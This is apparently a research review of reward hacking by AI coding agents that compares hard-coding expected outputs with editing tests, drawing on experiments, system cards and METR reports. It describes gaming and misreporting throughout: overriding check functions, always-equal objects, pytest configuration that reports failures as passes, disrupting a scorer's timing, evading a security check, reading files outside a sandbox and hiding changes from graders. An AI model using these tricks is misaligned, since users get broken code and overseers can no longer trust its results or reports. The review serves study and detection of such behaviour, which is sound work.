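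The agent also has to happen to try the cheat before training can reinforce it, however large the reward. If it edits tests in one of every thousand episodes, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight episodes will contain an edit. That is enough in a long training run, since each success makes the next attempt more likely.

### How access to the tests changes the reward

The agent's access to the tests determines which kind of cheating can earn a reward:

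| Access during training | Test editing | Special-casing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can read and change the tests that decide the reward | Can earn a reward | Can earn a reward |
| Agent can read those tests, but the grader restores them | Earns nothing extra | Can earn a reward |
| Agent sees some tests, but the grader adds protected held-out tests | Earns nothing extra | Earns a reward only if the held-out tests miss it |

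Special-casing is easier when the tests cover few inputs. An agent can pass five tests with a five-entry lookup table, and a crude heuristic also has a good chance of passing them. For a suite with thousands of varied inputs, the agent would need a much longer table, and at some point writing the real function may be easier.

When both methods can earn a reward, test editing is easier to learn as a habit. An agent that replaces the checking function with one that always returns True can make the same edit on the next task, whereas an agent that hard-codes outputs has to find and copy new answers each time. Training therefore reinforces nearly identical text across many tasks when the edits succeed, but hard-coded programs share only a general pattern. This would help explain why some models settle on a single edit and use it almost every time.

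### Learning to overwrite the tests

An experiment with contest problems from the website LeetCode shows how quickly this can happen. The grader called a function named `run_tests()`, which a model could replace by defining its own version in its answer. The prompt named the function but did not mention that the model could redefine it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard problems.

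Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in only 0.09% of its answers, or about one attempt every four training steps at 256 answers per step. It still discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, about 79% of its answers to new problems passed only because of its own `run_tests()`. A copy trained on the same problems without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time, so the behaviour came from the reward rather than simple confusion about the prompt.

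An edit doesn't have to work often to be worth trying. In this experiment a correct answer earned 3 points and proper formatting another 0.5. In one run, a simulated monitor caught 90% of the cheats and withheld their 3 points. The average reward for cheating was then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5, so cheating still earned more on average on problems the model couldn't solve, and that run ended with a high rate of cheating. If the grader had also deducted a point for every cheat it caught, the average reward for cheating would have fallen to −0.1. A larger deduction would also penalize honest answers more heavily when the monitor flags them by mistake, which it sometimes does.

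*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines where the first attempts come from. In its task, a model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another contains the function that checks the answer. The model can change both files. Training rewards any pass, while the researchers separately check whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

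Only two of the eight models they trained this way learned to cheat. The team then repeated the training, but first had the models imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the tests. About 1.2% of these solutions were cheats, because the team had kept every passing solution without checking how it passed. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but two that had not learned to cheat before, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, ended up cheating in more than 96% of cases.

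When the team removed the cheats from the examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero throughout. The loophole and the reward were the same, so the examples evidently made the difference. But they weren't enough to make every model cheat. Llama 3.1 8B imitated the same cheats and hardly ever used them afterwards.

The examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always replaced the checking function with one that returned True. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without any examples, left that function alone and changed the target instead. In the puzzle above, it could make 175 from the four numbers, so it changed the target from 57 to 175. The two models differed in size as well as training, so the comparison doesn't prove that the examples caused the difference.

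Changing the target is closer to test editing than to special-casing because it changes what the check requires, even though the target is in the same file as the answer. Special-casing has no real equivalent here, since each puzzle requires a single answer and any answer that passes the original check is correct.

Similar behaviour has appeared in larger systems. Khalifa and colleagues summarise work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (March 2025), in which o3-mini had access to the programs and the tests. The model first learned overt tricks such as rewriting grading scripts and overriding the functions that verified its work.

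### Both behaviours in one training run

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) used coding environments from the company's own training. The researchers told a model about ways to defeat the tests, either in its prompt or through specially written training documents, and then rewarded it for passing. The model learned to use these tricks, and it also misbehaved in other settings, including by sabotaging safety-related code.

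*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) followed this design with four open models and described the models' methods in more detail. Training used 1,461 difficult contest problems, with at most ten tests each. The models learned about three tricks: ending the test process early, returning an object that equals anything, and adding a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes.

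The reward came from an ordinary pytest run, which any of the three tricks could defeat. A separate strict grader, which did not affect the reward, called each program directly in an isolated process and compared its answers with the expected ones. Since this grader blocked the three tricks, a program that passed pytest but failed the strict grader had probably cheated.

After learning about the tricks from documents, all four models began to cheat. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the configuration file. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also learned to end the process early, but it started later and did so less often.

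The two Qwen models also sometimes passed the strict grader, mainly by hard-coding the expected outputs. The grader couldn't detect this because it used the same test inputs as pytest. This is direct evidence that one reward can strengthen both hard-coding and tampering in the same model during the same run.

Hu and colleagues' count of confirmed cheats doesn't show how often the two behaviours occurred in the same program. They counted a program only if it used one of the three tricks, passed pytest and failed the strict grader. A program that used the configuration file and also stored the correct outputs would pass both graders, so it wouldn't be counted.

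Prior knowledge may also affect which method becomes most common. In a version where the prompt described the three tricks, nearly all passing programs used one of them, usually the early exit, and almost none passed the strict grader. Prohibiting the tricks in the prompt delayed the cheating and reduced it somewhat, but didn't prevent it. The two versions also differed in their starting models and training settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of describing the tricks.

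### What grows when edits stop working

Developers who train models on real software projects report another shortcut, in which the agent finds the published fix and copies it. In *The Verification Horizon*, episodes in which the agent retrieved a published fix passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. This was the clearest success among the seven suspicious behaviours the paper reviewed. In other episodes, the agent tampered with tests, tampered with the evaluation software, or overfitted to visible tests, and all three kinds of episode passed less often than average.

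The advantage compares an episode only with other attempts at the same task, so pass rates below the overall average of 60% don't show that training was discouraging those three behaviours. Suppose an agent tampers with the tests mainly on hard tasks, where its honest attempts pass 20% of the time and its tampering attempts pass 47% of the time. Training would then strengthen tampering on those tasks, even though 47% is well below the overall average. We would need the pass rates within each task to tell whether training encouraged or discouraged each behaviour.

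The Qwen Team also found that, as training continued, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. The team then added a monitor that reviewed each episode's commands and network access and lowered the reward for suspicious behaviour. On three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of episodes that both passed and triggered the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while passes without suspicious behaviour rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Most of the patterns the team describes involve searching for the original fix, so these figures are weak evidence of how much special-casing or test editing the monitor prevented.

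*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the training of Xiaomi's language model, likewise describes leaked solutions as the recurring problem in software repair. The developers had an agent attack their training environments until it could no longer find a working exploit. It found many weaknesses that they had not seen during training and their existing clean-up procedures had missed. Closing off one method therefore does not guarantee that the model will go back to solving the task honestly.

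### Does one behaviour lead to the other?

If both behaviours come from a general willingness to pass tests by any means, training that strengthens one should make the other more common. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested a related idea in 2024, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a reward, from flattering users about politics to altering a checklist of completed work. They then gave it the chance to change the code that calculated its reward. It changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did in 100,000.

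That was an early sign that training on easier kinds of gaming could lead to tampering, but the rate was only 0.14%, and the earlier stages didn't include hard-coding outputs to pass unit tests. Later experiments with newer models found much more frequent cheating, but they mostly didn't test the step from easier gaming to tampering.

Khalifa and colleagues provide the closest test, in the opposite direction. After training models on the number puzzles, where the main cheat was to override the check, they gave them ordinary programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval. Each model could see up to three tests per problem. GPT-5-nano then looked for programs that copied values from those tests or returned a constant chosen to pass them. These are the shares it found among programs that passed the visible tests:

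| Model | Hard-coded before training | Hard-coded after training on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

In one task, the model had to write a function that finds the largest divisor of a number, excluding the number itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model wrote a function that always returns 1. In a comment, it explained that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward rather than one particular technique.

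The results support that conclusion, but a decline in programming ability could also explain them. Some of the models got worse at solving the puzzles honestly as they learned to cheat. If they also got worse at ordinary programming, hard-coded programs would make up a larger share of their passes without becoming more common. For example, if 4 of a model's 100 passes are hard-coded, the share is 4%. If it still hard-codes 4 but solves only 6 honestly, the share rises to 40%.

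Penalising cheats on the number puzzles also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's hard-coding share on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. This again suggests a link between the behaviours, but the penalised models also kept more of their ability to solve the puzzles honestly, so the same alternative explanation remains possible. The count covered only hard-coding, not attempts to edit the HumanEval tests.

### Transfer differs between models

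*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested whether models trained to cheat in some ways also cheat in ways they have never practised. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. It trained models to imitate 371 cheats covering 13 of these kinds, then tested them on the other 13.

Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded in about 35% of cases when the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Testing only their ability to find unfamiliar exploits would have missed this difference, because the two models were about equally able.

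Reinforcement learning without such examples produced little cheating in the smaller Qwen 3 models that EleutherAI tried. In the LeetCode experiment, by contrast, an even smaller Qwen 3 model learned to cheat in most of its answers. A single trick worked on every problem in that experiment. EleutherAI's problems needed different exploits, some of them difficult, so the models could not keep repeating the first one that worked.

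*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) also trained models to imitate cheating, using short conversations in which an assistant games the way its work is judged. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with programming. The models went on to cheat on new and more realistic tasks, which suggests they had learned something broader than a particular coding trick.

Researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding tasks with exploitable graders, without first teaching them how to exploit the graders. In one group of these tasks, GPT-OSS mostly overwrote the tests or read the expected outputs from them and returned those, while Kimi mostly hard-coded the outputs by hand. After training, both models cheated more in unfamiliar settings than they had before, but they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. The researchers' best guess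 was that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a strong general drive to maximise reward.

If both behaviours come from one disposition, a developer who makes the tests read-only should expect more special-casing instead of test edits, and evidence of either behaviour should increase suspicion of the other. If they are separate habits, the developer may need to find and train away each one. The experiments so far fit a mixture, in which willingness to cheat spreads to new situations to some extent but the preferred method depends on the model.

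EleutherAI and Taylor and colleagues trained on mixed sets of cheats, so we can't tell from their totals whether special-casing itself led to test editing. Learning a cheat by imitation also differs from discovering it through trial and reward. A better experiment would train two copies of a model, rewarding one only for special-casing and the other only for editing tests. It would then give both copies new tasks where either method works, record every attempt, and check that the copies were still equally good at honest programming.

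### Why agents make edits that earn nothing

An agent may edit tests even when the edit can't affect its score. The simplest explanation is that it learned to edit tests in environments where doing so raised its score. Training changes the model's tendencies, and the model may not recognise when a new grader restores the original tests.

Training can also reinforce a useless edit when the program is correct. In the LeetCode experiment, about 14% of the trained model's answers to new problems were correct but also defined a replacement for `run_tests()`. The replacement did nothing to solve the problem, but training strengthened it along with the rest of the answer.

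Attempts to replace the function still became more common when the researchers excluded successful cheats from training. They used a perfectly accurate monitor to discard every answer that passed only through the loophole, but kept correct answers that also contained an attempt to use it. In the final model, 0.9% of answers were cheats. Penalising the cheats instead of discarding them kept the rate at about 0%.

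Restoring the tests may not remove an existing habit quickly either. If every attempt at a task fails, the model gets no training signal from it, so an agent that edited the tests each time is no less likely to do it again. If some honest attempts pass, failed edits and failed honest attempts both get a negative advantage. Training then favours the successful programs, but the penalty is not specific to editing the tests.

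## Documented incidents from 2024 to 2026 and whether they mix the two

Incidents usually become public when a developer or an outside evaluator notices something odd in a transcript and describes it in a few sentences, whereas experiments can count what agents do in every attempt. Several incident descriptions mention both hard-coded outputs and changed tests, but "mixing" the two can mean three different things.

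### Three senses of "mixed"

In a mixed report, a developer describes both behaviours, but they may come from different episodes. One agent might hard-code the answers to the five primality tests, while another deletes a test during a different task.

In a mixed episode, one agent both hard-codes outputs and edits tests on the same task. Suppose `is_prime` had a sixth test that contradicted the test for 9. An agent could hard-code answers for the other four numbers, find that no answer for 9 passes both tests, and delete one of those tests.

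A mixed act is a single change with features of both behaviours. In ImpossibleBench, for example, GPT-5 used an object that compares as equal to anything. The object is part of the program, but it has the same effect as weakening an assertion in the tests.

A mixed report shows that one model, or at least one group of models, can produce both behaviours. A mixed episode is stronger evidence because it shows that the same agent will use both to get a single pass. A mixed act shows that the two behaviours are hard to tell apart in that case, but not that the agent would also edit a test file.

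Even a report that gives a separate rate for each behaviour leaves the number of mixed episodes open. If a share *a* of episodes contains special-casing and a share *b* contains test editing, then

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

The Qwen Team reviewed one model's training episodes and found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of them and tampering with tests in 3.7%. The share with both could therefore be anything from 0% to 3.7%.

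### The AI Scientist's time limit

The Tokyo company Sakana AI reported an early incident from August 2024 involving The AI Scientist, its system that uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results. When some experiments exceeded the time limit the developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The incident involved no unit tests.

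There were no expected outputs to copy, so the system could not have special-cased anything. Extending the limit is closer to changing the test runner, and the Qwen Team counts changed time limits as tampering with evaluation software. But a time limit isn't a check on whether a result is correct. An experiment that ran for longer would still produce its real result, whereas a broken `is_prime` with edited tests appears correct. The agent removed a restriction, and the incident isn't mixed in any of the three senses.

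### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's problematic tests

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a February 2025 document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, reports hard-coded outputs and edited tests together. In coding environments such as Claude Code, the model occasionally made tests pass without a general solution. Most often it returned the expected values directly, but it also changed problematic tests to match its code's output.

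Anthropic used "special-casing" for both hard-coding outputs and editing tests. Anyone who reads the term in this report's narrower sense would miss that the model sometimes changed the tests.

The model typically tried several general solutions first, running the tests and looking for bugs when they failed. After repeated failures, it sometimes added a special case for the tests that still failed. This was particularly likely when it could not find a complete solution, when the tests had conflicting requirements, or when unusual inputs did not fit a general method.

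The honest attempts and the cheat that follows them happen within one episode, but Anthropic describes no episode in which the model special-cased one test and edited another. Such episodes are plausible, because the same difficulties came before both behaviours and a task with several failing tests gives a stuck agent several chances to cheat. Conflicting tests could also lead an agent to switch from one behaviour to the other.

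User testing had not revealed this behaviour because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after many attempts. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. A separate search of the model's written reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts found no reward hacking, so a developer who sampled only such prompts might have concluded that the model never did it.

The classifiers' findings came without counts, so "most often" is the only indication of the two behaviours' relative frequency. Anthropic recommends that developers watch for three signs. Comments that mention particular tests suggest special-casing, and unexpected changes to test files suggest test editing. Repeated editing and testing of a single file suggests only that the agent is stuck. A developer who recorded these signs for each session could estimate how often the two behaviours occur together.

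The model often, but not always, labelled its special cases with comments such as "# special case for test XYZ", so comments are a helpful but unreliable sign. Its written reasoning could also leave out what influenced an answer. When Anthropic planted clues in the questions of two exams, the model's reasoning scored zero on both for acknowledging clues in the reward-hacking category.

### o3 and METR's scoring code

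METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes examples from software development and AI research tasks. METR had tried the tasks on people and agents beforehand to make them clear and hard to cheat on. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3, but METR saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

According to METR, the models tried to raise their scores, often successfully, by changing the tests or scoring code, obtaining an existing solution or answer that the scorer used to check their work, or exploiting other loopholes. Changing the tests or scoring code is test editing. Returning an answer taken from the scorer is closer to hard-coding, so this report also includes both methods, although it covers several models.

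One of o3's programs comes close to mixing the two. The task was to write a fast kernel (a small program for a graphics processor), which the scoring code compared with a reference version. The program searched the running scoring code for the correct answer it had already calculated, and returned that answer. It also disabled the step that makes the scoring code wait for the graphics processor to finish, so the scoring code could not time the program correctly.

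Falsifying the time is tampering. Reading the scorer's answer while the program runs is one of the acts we left unclassified earlier. If we count it as special-casing, the episode contains both behaviours. The agent may have combined them because the score depended on correctness and speed, and each trick addressed one of these. A unit test that only compares outputs gives an agent less reason to combine tricks.

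The models also showed that they knew they were acting against the user's intentions, and disavowed cheating when asked. METR therefore rejects the explanation that they couldn't understand what users wanted. This finding applies equally to copied answers and changed tests, so it doesn't help determine whether the two have a common cause.

### A display object written by Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 sorts the models' hacks into three groups and gives an example of each from Opus 4. The example for the first group, overfitting and hard-coding, is ordinary special-casing. The agent was adding size tracking to a library that parses queries, and one test expected a size of 10 that the agent could not derive. It wrote a branch that sets the size to 10 for that test's input, commented "This is clearly a hack", made a couple more attempts, and submitted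 the branch anyway.

In a more unusual example, an agent was asked to write a function that lays out text for a console display. The agent decided that a supplied test contradicted the function's description. After several attempts to satisfy both, it made the function return a new object called `TestCompatibleCanvas`, which replaces the display library's usual way of producing content and supplies content prepared to pass the test.

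The agent changed only the program and left the supplied test alone, which points to special-casing, but the published code calculates the content from the function's input instead of using a lookup table. The object also overrides the method that reports what the display contains, so the test no longer checks what the library would normally produce. Anthropic says this "essentially bypasses the test". The incident mixes the two methods because the agent's ordinary program code also controls what the test can check.

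Anthropic groups such objects with "overly permissive tests that pass under most if not all conditions". A count for this group would therefore include both changes to a program and weak tests.

The remaining group is programs that detect when a test is running. The example is the version-number program described earlier, which raises the expected error only if one particular test has called it. This can also count as a mixed act, though a weaker one. The agent changes only the program, and the test checks its behaviour properly, but that behaviour depends on which test called the program as well as on the input.

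None of these transcripts shows an agent editing a test it had been given, so they are better evidence of single acts that mix the two methods than of episodes that include both. The models may still have edited such tests, since Anthropic chose only one example for each group.

### What the hack rates combine

System cards also report hacking rates, which reveal less than examples about whether agents mix the two methods. Anthropic gave Claude Code tasks that resembled real user requests but were impossible to complete because of a defect such as a bug in a test or a missing software component. The agent worked in a sandbox that accepted all its actions, and a classifier then judged whether it had hacked the task. A second version added an instruction to report incorrect tests and not to hard-code anything.

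The table combines these results with those Anthropic published in February 2026 in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The solvable tasks are those on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat.

| Model | Solvable tasks, classifier | Solvable tasks, hidden tests | Impossible tasks, no instruction | Impossible tasks, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 44% | 23% | 78% | 80% |
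| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 3% | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 28% |

Anthropic has corrected some of the 2025 figures. It originally reported that the instruction lowered the rate on impossible tasks to 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. It changed these figures to 19% and 7% in August 2025 and updated the original system card in September. The comment beneath the table in that card still describes a reduction of more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4, but the corrected figures give reductions of about 2.7-fold and 7.3-fold. The comment also suggests that Opus 4 may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4, although Sonnet 4 has the larger reduction in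 the corrected figures.

Cheating on the solvable tasks has almost disappeared. On the impossible tasks, Opus 4.6 without the instruction hacked about as often as Opus 4 (50% and 51%). With the instruction, Sonnet 4 still has the lowest rate in the table. As with EvilGenie's unchanged problems, newer models may be able to solve the solvable tasks without cheating, so the zeros are weak evidence of what they do when they are stuck.

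None of the rates is broken down by behaviour. If a classifier flags half of a model's attempts, those could all be hard-coded outputs, all edited tests, or a mix. Some may be neither, because an agent can fake other things when a task has a missing component.

Anthropic reports that "hard-coding behavior" fell by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4 compared with Sonnet 3.7. The caption of the accompanying chart labels the averages "reward hacking rates", so it is unclear whether they include test edits.

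The rates also depend on the environment. The classifier flagged 54% of Sonnet 3.7's attempts in one of two training environments and only 4% in the other. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also hacked far more in the first. The balance between special-casing and test editing could vary just as much, so even an accurate breakdown from one environment might not apply to another.

### Short descriptions from 2026

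For its automated behavioural audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic had another model run about 3,280 investigations in simulated settings. In some of them, Sonnet 4.6 was doing test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the program, and the tests were clearly wrong. It occasionally wrote clearly unusable code that passed these tests when it should have told the user about the problem. The cheating was therefore in the program, but the method is unclear from this description. The code could have contained stored outputs, a call counter or an object like the one Opus 4 wrote.

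While monitoring early internal use of Sonnet 4.6 for real work, Anthropic also found that the model had disabled code-formatting checks by overwriting the script that ran them with an empty one. This isn't test editing in the sense used here, because a formatting check covers the layout of code, not whether it works. It does resemble deleting a test, since the check can no longer fail.

A faulty security check was blocking all version-control commands from Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The agent rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognise it, but another safeguard blocked the command. Like special-casing, this workaround left the check intact and exploited its narrowness, but again no unit test was involved. The two models' workarounds resemble the two behaviours in this report, but they come from different models and episodes, so they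 don't show that one agent mixes the behaviours.

Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. That rate presumably excludes test edits that the grader reverts, since they would not count as successful.

Some of the cheating in that training run had nothing to do with tests. A small share of the computer-use tasks presented a login screen without providing a password, which inadvertently rewarded agents for guessing one. When Anthropic later tested its models in environments that had not had this problem in training, they tried to guess passwords every time. A total for cheating in training may therefore include behaviour that is neither special-casing nor test editing.

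An outside partner reported another incident with Fable 5.1. During an evaluation, the agent could send code to a compiler outside its sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to see. Anthropic says the agent used the information to complete its task and calls this tendency closely related to reward hacking, but doesn't say what the files contained. If they held expected outputs, the case would resemble a program that reads its answers from the test file.

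The latest example is equally hard to classify. In a summary of its tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) mentions that Claude models sometimes hid code changes from the automated grader so that their work would pass. The hidden changes could have been edited tests, which the grader would otherwise have reverted, or special cases in the program, which it would have rejected.

Anthropic also tested whether Sonnet 5.5 discloses hidden changes. It gave the model records of such sessions and asked it to summarise the work, without asking about the changes. The model mentioned them 96.2% of the time. That is encouraging for anyone who relies on an agent's own account of its work, but it doesn't show how often the model hides changes or what kind it hides.

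### Knowing about a scorer

Agents often think about how their work will be graded, even when they don't cheat. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a grader in most of its longer coding episodes, although the prompt had not mentioned one. Anthropic believes that most of the cases it flagged involved no attempt to exploit the grader. Such reasoning is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking, and it can't show whether an agent would hard-code outputs or edit tests.

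In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents attacked another organisation's systems without hard-coding expected outputs or editing unit tests, so the incident is an example of neither method.

### Which kinds of mixing have evidence

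| Case | What the agent changed | Setting | Source of the evidence | Kind of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, 2024 | Its own time limit | Automated research | Developers' account | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Programs, and sometimes tests | Coding environments | Classifiers on training transcripts | Mixed report; mixed episodes plausible |
| Claude Opus 4's display object, May 2025 | The program, including what the test could observe | Coding task with a contradictory test | Published transcript | Mixed act |
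| Claude Opus 4's version check, May 2025 | The program, which detected a particular test | Coding task with a wrong test | Published transcript | Arguably a mixed act |
| o3 and other models, June 2025 | Tests or scoring code; some models copied answers | METR's evaluations | METR's examples | Mixed report |
| o3's kernel, June 2025 | The program, which copied the scorer's answer and disrupted its timing | Speed-optimisation task | METR's example | Possibly a mixed episode |
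| Impossible tasks, 2025–2026 | Not specified | Anthropic's evaluations | Classifier rates | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's unusable code, February 2026 | The program | Simulated audit | Short description | Unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's formatting check, February 2026 | The check's script | Internal use | Monitoring | None |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Another organisation's systems | Cybersecurity evaluation | METR's investigation | None |
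| Fable 5.1's compiler access, September 2026 | Nothing outside the evaluation | Partner's evaluation | Partner's report | Unclear |
| Hidden changes by Claude models, reported October 2026 | Code, of an unspecified kind | Training | Short description | Unclear |

The reports with the clearest support describe both behaviours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned expected values and changed tests, so a single model can do both outside an experiment designed to tempt it. METR also found both behaviours, but across a group of models, so its findings are weaker evidence about any one of them.

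There is also good evidence of acts that combine hard-coded outputs with edited tests, because anyone can read the code Opus 4 wrote and see how it works, and the disagreement is about what to call it.

Episodes that mix the two are rarer in the published record. The two clear examples are Gemini 3.1 Pro's episodes in Gomez's experiment. Among the incidents, o3's kernel comes closest, but it counts as mixed only if copying an answer from the scorer is special-casing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may well have produced mixed episodes during training, but Anthropic's account doesn't describe any.

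The impossible-task rates and the short descriptions from 2026 don't have enough detail to show whether agents combine hard-coded outputs with edited tests. Sonnet 4.6's 40% rate could come entirely from hard-coded outputs, entirely from edited tests, or entirely from hacks that used both. Only the zeros in the table of rates give information about each behaviour separately, and only if the classifier checked for both.

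## How to label an incident

Many of these incidents are hard to classify because whoever recorded them used a single label, such as "hack" or "tampering". Such a label can't show whether an agent hard-coded outputs, edited tests or did both, and it often leaves out whether the program worked.

### One label per episode

Suppose an agent working on `is_prime` stores the right answers for 1, 2, 9 and 17, returns True for every other number, and changes the test for 20 to expect True. The episode contains both special-casing and test editing, but a classifier that must choose one category will record only one of them. A researcher who counts these labels will never see the two behaviours together, even when agents did both.

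Several of the published counts have this problem. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues put each submission in one of six categories, which mix acts, such as "deleted test file", with results, such as "legitimate and correct". On the 145 sound problems, 58.6% of Gemini's submissions are labeled "legitimate and correct". But the five labeled "deleted test file" and the one labeled "modified test file" were also correct, so Gemini solved 62.8% of the problems.

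Thaman gives each episode one primary label, which hides mixed episodes in the same way. The Qwen Team lets an episode count under more than one label, but doesn't report how many episodes are mixed.

Gomez's published hard-coding counts are also exclusive. A reader can recover the overlap here, but only because Gomez published the judge's own verdicts in a separate table. That table contains 100 episodes across the four main conditions, while the exclusive counts contain 98. The difference is the two mixed episodes.

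A simple improvement is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each episode, one about special-casing and one about test editing. An episode that involves both then gets a yes to each.

### What each detector misses

The two questions need different evidence. Gomez's judge received the problem statement and the final program, but no record of the agent's commands. Changing an expected value in a test file doesn't change the program, so the judge flagged only 2 of the 95 programs that came with an edited test file. Its other verdicts may well be right about the programs, but they are not evidence that the agent left the tests alone.

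A judge that reads only the program can also mislabel special-casing. Gabor and colleagues didn't show their judges the test cases. One problem had a wrong expected output, and a program written to match it could look to them like an honest mistake. As a judge, GPT-5 missed two hacks, both from this problem.

GPT-5 also produced false positives. In another problem, the tests required a different number of decimal places for each answer. Some programs calculated the right value and then checked whether it was close to a known answer, such as 33.4, to decide how to print it. GPT-5 classified two of these programs as reward hacks. Gabor and colleagues disagreed, because the programs had solved the problem and hard-coded only the formatting.

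Gomez checked for test edits by comparing a hash of each test file at the start of the episode with one at the end. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. This audit can't detect special-casing, because a lookup table in the program leaves the test files intact. It would also miss an edit that the agent reversed before the end, or a change to a file outside the audit, such as the test runner's configuration. It also can't distinguish a corrected typo from a deleted assertion, because it flags both.

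Using both detectors closes the largest gaps. To catch temporary edits, a reviewer also needs the record of the agent's actions during the episode.

### Labelling each edit

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, October 2026) uses such records. It draws on 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B attempting contest problems from ImpossibleBench with contradictory tests. The model successfully hacked the tests in 42 of them.

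For those 42 runs, the team used another model, GLM-5, to classify every command that wrote to the program file or the test file. There were 166 such edits, about four per run, and they include ordinary programming as well as hacks. GLM-5 labeled whether each edit implemented a hack and assigned it a mechanism: hidden state (such as a call counter), special-casing, inspecting the tests or the calling code, modifying the tests, or something else.

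If an agent special-cases an input in one edit and changes a test in the next, these labels record both acts and their order. They could show whether agents try one method, fail and switch to the other. Meek and colleagues give no breakdown by mechanism, so the number of mixed runs among the 42 is unknown. They needed the labels to find patterns inside the model that precede a hack and can be used to prevent it.

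Labelling edits still forces a choice when one edit uses two mechanisms, since each edit gets only one label. For example, a single command could write a lookup table to the program file and delete a test, and the data would record only one of those acts. GLM-5 also judged each edit without seeing the others, so it could miss a trick that the agent built up over several small changes.

Meek and colleagues used a different rule to judge whole runs. A run ends in an "honest submission" if the last submitted program is an honest attempt, even if the agent wrote a hack earlier and then removed it. A run could therefore contain edits labelled as hacks and still count as honest.

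### Judging the act or the outcome

Under an act-based definition, an agent that hard-codes an answer or edits a test without authorisation has hacked, even if its program is correct. Under an outcome-based definition, the agent has hacked only if it also presents an incorrect program as correct.

Gomez chose an act-based definition before analysing the data, and counted every test edit without asking whether it was authorised, partly because a reviewer can apply such a definition without deciding which programs are correct. This mattered in the study because a mistake in the correctness check for one problem had made ten correct programs look like wrong ones that had passed because of edited tests. Gomez found the mistake when a second model wrote its own check. Correcting it changed some outcome labels, but not whether the agents had edited the test files.

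Another reason was that the written policy in the experiment prohibited changing tests regardless of the result. This supports the definition only where agents received the policy. In the condition with no intervention, the prompt allowed agents to edit files and instructed them to keep going until their program passed all the tests. It contained no rule against changing the tests, so calling the 35 edits in that condition unauthorised requires an assumption about what the developer would have wanted.

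Gomez also wanted to be consistent with EvilGenie, where Gabor and colleagues counted Gemini's unneeded edit of the test script as a hack. But Gabor and colleagues excluded Gemini's deletions of the test file, partly because the deletions didn't improve the agent's score. So they took the outcome into account for the deletions, but judged the edit by the act itself.

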